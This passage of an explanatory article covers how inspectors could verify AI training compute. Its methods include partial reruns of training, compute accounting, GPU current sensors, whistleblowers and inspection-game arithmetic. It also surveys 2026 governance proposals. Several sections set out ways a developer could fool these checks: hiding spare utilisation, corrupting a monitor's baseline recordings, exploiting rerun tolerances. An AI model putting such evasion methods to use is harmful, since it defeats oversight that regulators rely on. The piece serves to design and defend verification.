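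A rational cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose the four checks in the table would catch a violation with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 20%. The chance of catching such a cheat is then about 20%, and improving the 95% check to 99% would not raise that chance.

### One training run through the checks

Suppose a developer declares a site with 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The developer says that for 90 days half of them trained one model at 30% utilisation while the other half answered customers' questions. By these figures, the training run used about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

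Under the working paper's scheme, the declaration would include the model's weights, its training data and code, and intermediate results from the run. Developers guard all of these closely, so a developer could keep the files and hand over only a hash of each, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The hash does not reveal the file's contents, but it will no longer match the file if the developer changes it later.

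The inspector then repeats part of the run. Suppose the developer saved the model's parameters at 1,000 regular intervals. The inspector picks some intervals at random, loads the parameters saved at the start of each, repeats the declared training on a trusted computer, and compares the result with the parameters saved at the end. As with requests to return randomly chosen chips, if 5% of the intervals were falsely declared, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

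Repeating 60 of the 1,000 intervals takes 6% of the original computing, or 54,000 days of work by one chip. A trusted cluster with 1,000 similar chips would need 54 days. If only one interval is false, the inspector has a 6% chance of picking it. The inspector should also repeat the first interval every time, because a developer could otherwise start from a model it had secretly trained elsewhere and leave that earlier compute out of the total.

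Chips do not always perform the same additions in the same order, so rerunning honestly reported training can give slightly different numbers. The inspector therefore has to allow small differences, which a dishonest developer might exploit. The working paper's list of unsolved problems includes detecting code and data designed to fool an inspector who reruns only part of the training.

A successful repeat supports the claim that the declared computation produced the declared model. It does not show what else the chips did, so the inspector also needs compute accounting, which means checking that the declared uses add up to all the work the site could have done.

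In 90 days, 20,000 chips provide 1.8 million chip-days. The developer declared 900,000 for training and 900,000 for customers. If the training really ran at 40% utilisation instead of 30%, it needed only 675,000 chip-days. The remaining 225,000 chip-days would be enough for a secret run of about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though the declared model and its compute total are both correct.

To catch this, the inspector needs to know what utilisation the developer could have achieved, which is another open problem in the working paper. Timing the repeated intervals would help, but 1,000 chips may not have the same communication delays as 10,000.

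Measurement errors also leave room for cheating. If the inspector's estimate of the work done at the site could be off by 10%, the declaration could omit as many as 180,000 chip-days, or about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. With a 20% error, the omission could reach 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Even perfect accounting at this site would not reveal hidden sites, so the inspector would have to look for those using chip sales records, inspections and satellite images.

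An agreement would also need detailed rules for counting compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that technical ambiguities in how compute is counted create loopholes.

### Sensors on power and network cables

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested whether an electrical sensor could expose undeclared training. The sensor, a coil that fits around the cable, measured the current supplied to a GPU, the usual type of AI chip. The recordings lasted 23.4 hours and covered idle time, training and inference (using a finished model to produce answers).

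Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the chip's current during the permitted uses, idling and inference, and had it flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings of training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between hidden training and declared inference, the model detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

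The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is low for one chip, but across 10,000 chips it would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An inspector could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raise them together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. This experiment does not show how well that would work in a full data centre.

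An operator could also cheat by corrupting the examples of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording them, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. By contrast, the failure was obvious when idle time was left out of the examples, because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of later idle time. An inspector should therefore control what the chips do during the recording, since a lack of alarms doesn't rule out corrupted examples.

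Kimpson's test suits a rule that bans training on particular chips. On the half of the example site where training is allowed, the sensor would have to distinguish the declared training run from a different one, which is harder.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector hash and time-stamp all network traffic entering or leaving the data centre. The developer would later have to show that the declared work matches that traffic. This would not establish whether the declared work was allowed or whether the developer has chips somewhere else.

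### What is possible now, and what has to be built

Two overviews of these methods seem to disagree about how soon inspectors could use them. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. In March 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, published a list of options that could be used sooner. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier paper, international inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately.

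Separating the task of counting chips from that of checking what they compute resolves most of the disagreement. MIRI's immediate option is for inspectors to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Its options for checking computation include keeping activity logs, rerunning part of the work on trusted hardware, and measuring power use and network traffic. MIRI warns that such indirect methods are hard to secure against a determined cheat and wants chips that are much harder to tamper with.

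| | Harack and colleagues | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Possible with existing technology | Agreements to pool AI resources, or to share chips and knowledge if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Counting chips in person, checking for tampering, installing cameras |
| Still to be built | Single-purpose verification devices for data centres, and a data centre that all sides can verify | Better tamper-proofing, secure chips or monitoring computers attached to them |
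| Time needed | Five years of serious effort for rules on data centre computing | Almost none for inspections, no date for the rest |
| Protection of secrets | Private computations in the shared data centre | Outside measurements, or protected areas inside chips that run only approved code |

The Oxford estimate is more cautious partly because Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that inspectors will have to check even secret military uses. An agreement limited to commercial training at large sites could need less. MIRI notes that some of these tools would be excessive for a national regulator, because companies are usually less willing than states to break the law.

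Much of what still has to be built is needed to protect confidential information. To repeat part of a training run, the inspector's computer needs the developer's weights, code and data, which a rival state would value highly. The working paper proposes a small cluster, physically secured by both sides, that can take in a lot of information but release little more than a verdict on compliance. Each side would have to trust hardware that the other could have altered.

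Power and network measurements reveal less about the developer's work but are easier to fool. States may agree more readily to declare where chips are than what the chips are used for. The working paper describes ownership and location as much less sensitive than weights and algorithms, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Arms control also provides precedents for the sensors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement with commentary, mentions a nuclear safeguards system that gathers more than a million pieces of encrypted data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors. Under the START I treaty, the two sides shared nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the information needed to interpret it.

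The draft also requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot yet check well enough, and to let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This gives owners a reason to make their chips easier to check, much as a pilot who wants to use busy US airspace has a reason to fit ADS-B. But the rule would be extremely expensive if the technical methods took five years to develop, because costly chips would sit unused in the meantime.

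### Whistleblowers

An employee can report a secret training run without sensors, and may know things that sensors don't measure, such as which model the chips were training and why the company hid the run. Internal documents from Venezuela's state oil company similarly showed where the tankers *Tulip* and *Skipper* had loaded. The working paper rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, and they can expose all four kinds of cheating in the table.

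Whether whistleblowers would expose a hidden training run depends on how many people know about it and how loyal those people are to the state. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 63% if 100 people know and 18% if 20 do. A state that chooses loyal staff and threatens their families could make a report much less likely, and fewer people may need to know as AI systems do more of the programming.

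Inspectors can also interview staff instead of waiting for them to come forward. The working paper suggests looking for inconsistencies between staff members' accounts, and MIRI mentions arranging such interviews in advance. An accusation could be mistaken or malicious, so it is better used to decide where to inspect than as proof.

### The arithmetic of trust

Game theorists study problems like this as inspection games, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other decides how often to look. In the simplest version, a cheat gains G, inspectors detect the cheating with probability p, and a cheat who is caught pays a penalty F. Cheating does not pay if

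p × F > G.

If the gain from cheating is 100 and the penalty is 500, the probability of detection has to be more than 20% to deter cheating. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection will not deter it.

This calculation assumes that the cheat keeps the gain after being caught. If inspectors can take it away, for instance by making the developer delete the model, the required probability falls to 16.7% (100 / 600). The calculation also assumes that the cheat knows the odds, cares only about the average result, and always pays when caught, but US regulators had watched the *Skipper* for years before anyone seized it. If governments impose the penalty in only half of the cases, the required probability doubles from 20% to 40%.

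This version also leaves out false alarms. If honest parties have a probability a of being wrongly penalised, they lose a × F on average, and the condition becomes (p − a) × F > G. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the inspectors need a detection probability above 25%.

An inspector who can decide each time whether to inspect has an incentive to stop if everybody complies. Suppose an inspection costs 2, catches cheating 90% of the time, and prevents a loss of 100 whenever it does. It is worth its cost only if the chance of cheating is above about 2.2% (2 / 90). But if the inspector stopped, cheating would become attractive again. An agreement can avoid this by fixing the inspection rate in advance. In this example, inspecting at random in more than 22.2% of periods gives an overall detection probability above 20%.

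Deterring a cheat is different from knowing whether a particular party has cheated. If a share s of parties cheat, d is the chance of detecting a cheat, and there are no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

P(cheating | nothing found) = s(1 − d) / (s(1 − d) + 1 − s).

If 20% of parties cheat and a check has a 90% chance of detecting a cheater, finding nothing lowers the estimated probability that a given party is cheating from 20% to 2.4% (0.02 / 0.82). If the chance of detection is 20%, finding nothing lowers it only to 16.7% (0.16 / 0.96).

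A check can therefore be good enough to deter cheating but not to reassure a rival. With a 25% chance of detection, cheating loses money in the earlier example, but a check that finds nothing lowers the estimated probability of cheating only from 20% to 15.8%. A government might accept this if it trusts the other side to calculate carefully, but it would want a better sensor if it suspects the other side is reckless or has much more to gain. The starting figure of 20% is also an assumption, and no survey of AI developers could establish it.

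Repeating a weak check helps if each attempt has an independent chance of detecting cheating. Five independent checks that each detect cheating 20% of the time would catch 67% of cheats, and finding nothing in all five would lower the estimated chance of cheating to 7.6%. But the same trick can defeat every check, as dummy servers allegedly did at two inspections in the Super Micro case.

An inspector's finding may be a false alarm. If 20% of parties cheat, and checks catch 90% of them but also flag 10% of honest parties, only about 69% of flagged parties would be cheats (0.18 / 0.26). The working paper therefore suggests first asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding more intrusive checks and, if necessary, requiring the developer to pause the cluster. It also suggests that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, so that a developer could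 not escape the checks by staying silent.

### What governments proposed in 2026

None of the main official initiatives of late 2026 provides for checking training compute or the location of chips.

The Paris Call, which leaders and companies signed on 9 November, came closest to mentioning checks on developers' declarations. Its text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results. But its commitments concern testing models, disclosing known risks, sharing information about serious incidents, and offering whistleblowers confidential channels. Those channels could help expose a false compute report, although the text doesn't mention that use.

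The Dutch government's list of signatories to the Paris Call names nine countries and nine companies, but neither the United States nor China. French President Emmanuel Macron later put the numbers at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The French group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

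At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, which he wanted states to develop within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Chips came up at the Barbados summit, but as something for poorer countries to share.

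Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of the four principles in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The announcement doesn't mention compute records, which those experts might need. The government's AI Security Institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, so the compact could still become more specific.

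In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international body that could "enable verification". The text of the appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), does not specify what the body would verify.

In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI developers also asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They did not ask for a slowdown now.

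Export controls may provide the first large trial of such tools. Avellar and Grunewald argue that checks on exported chips would let governments test methods that a broader agreement could later use. The location checks that Congress was considering in December 2026 would begin that testing, but they would not test compute accounting or the rerunning of parts of training runs.
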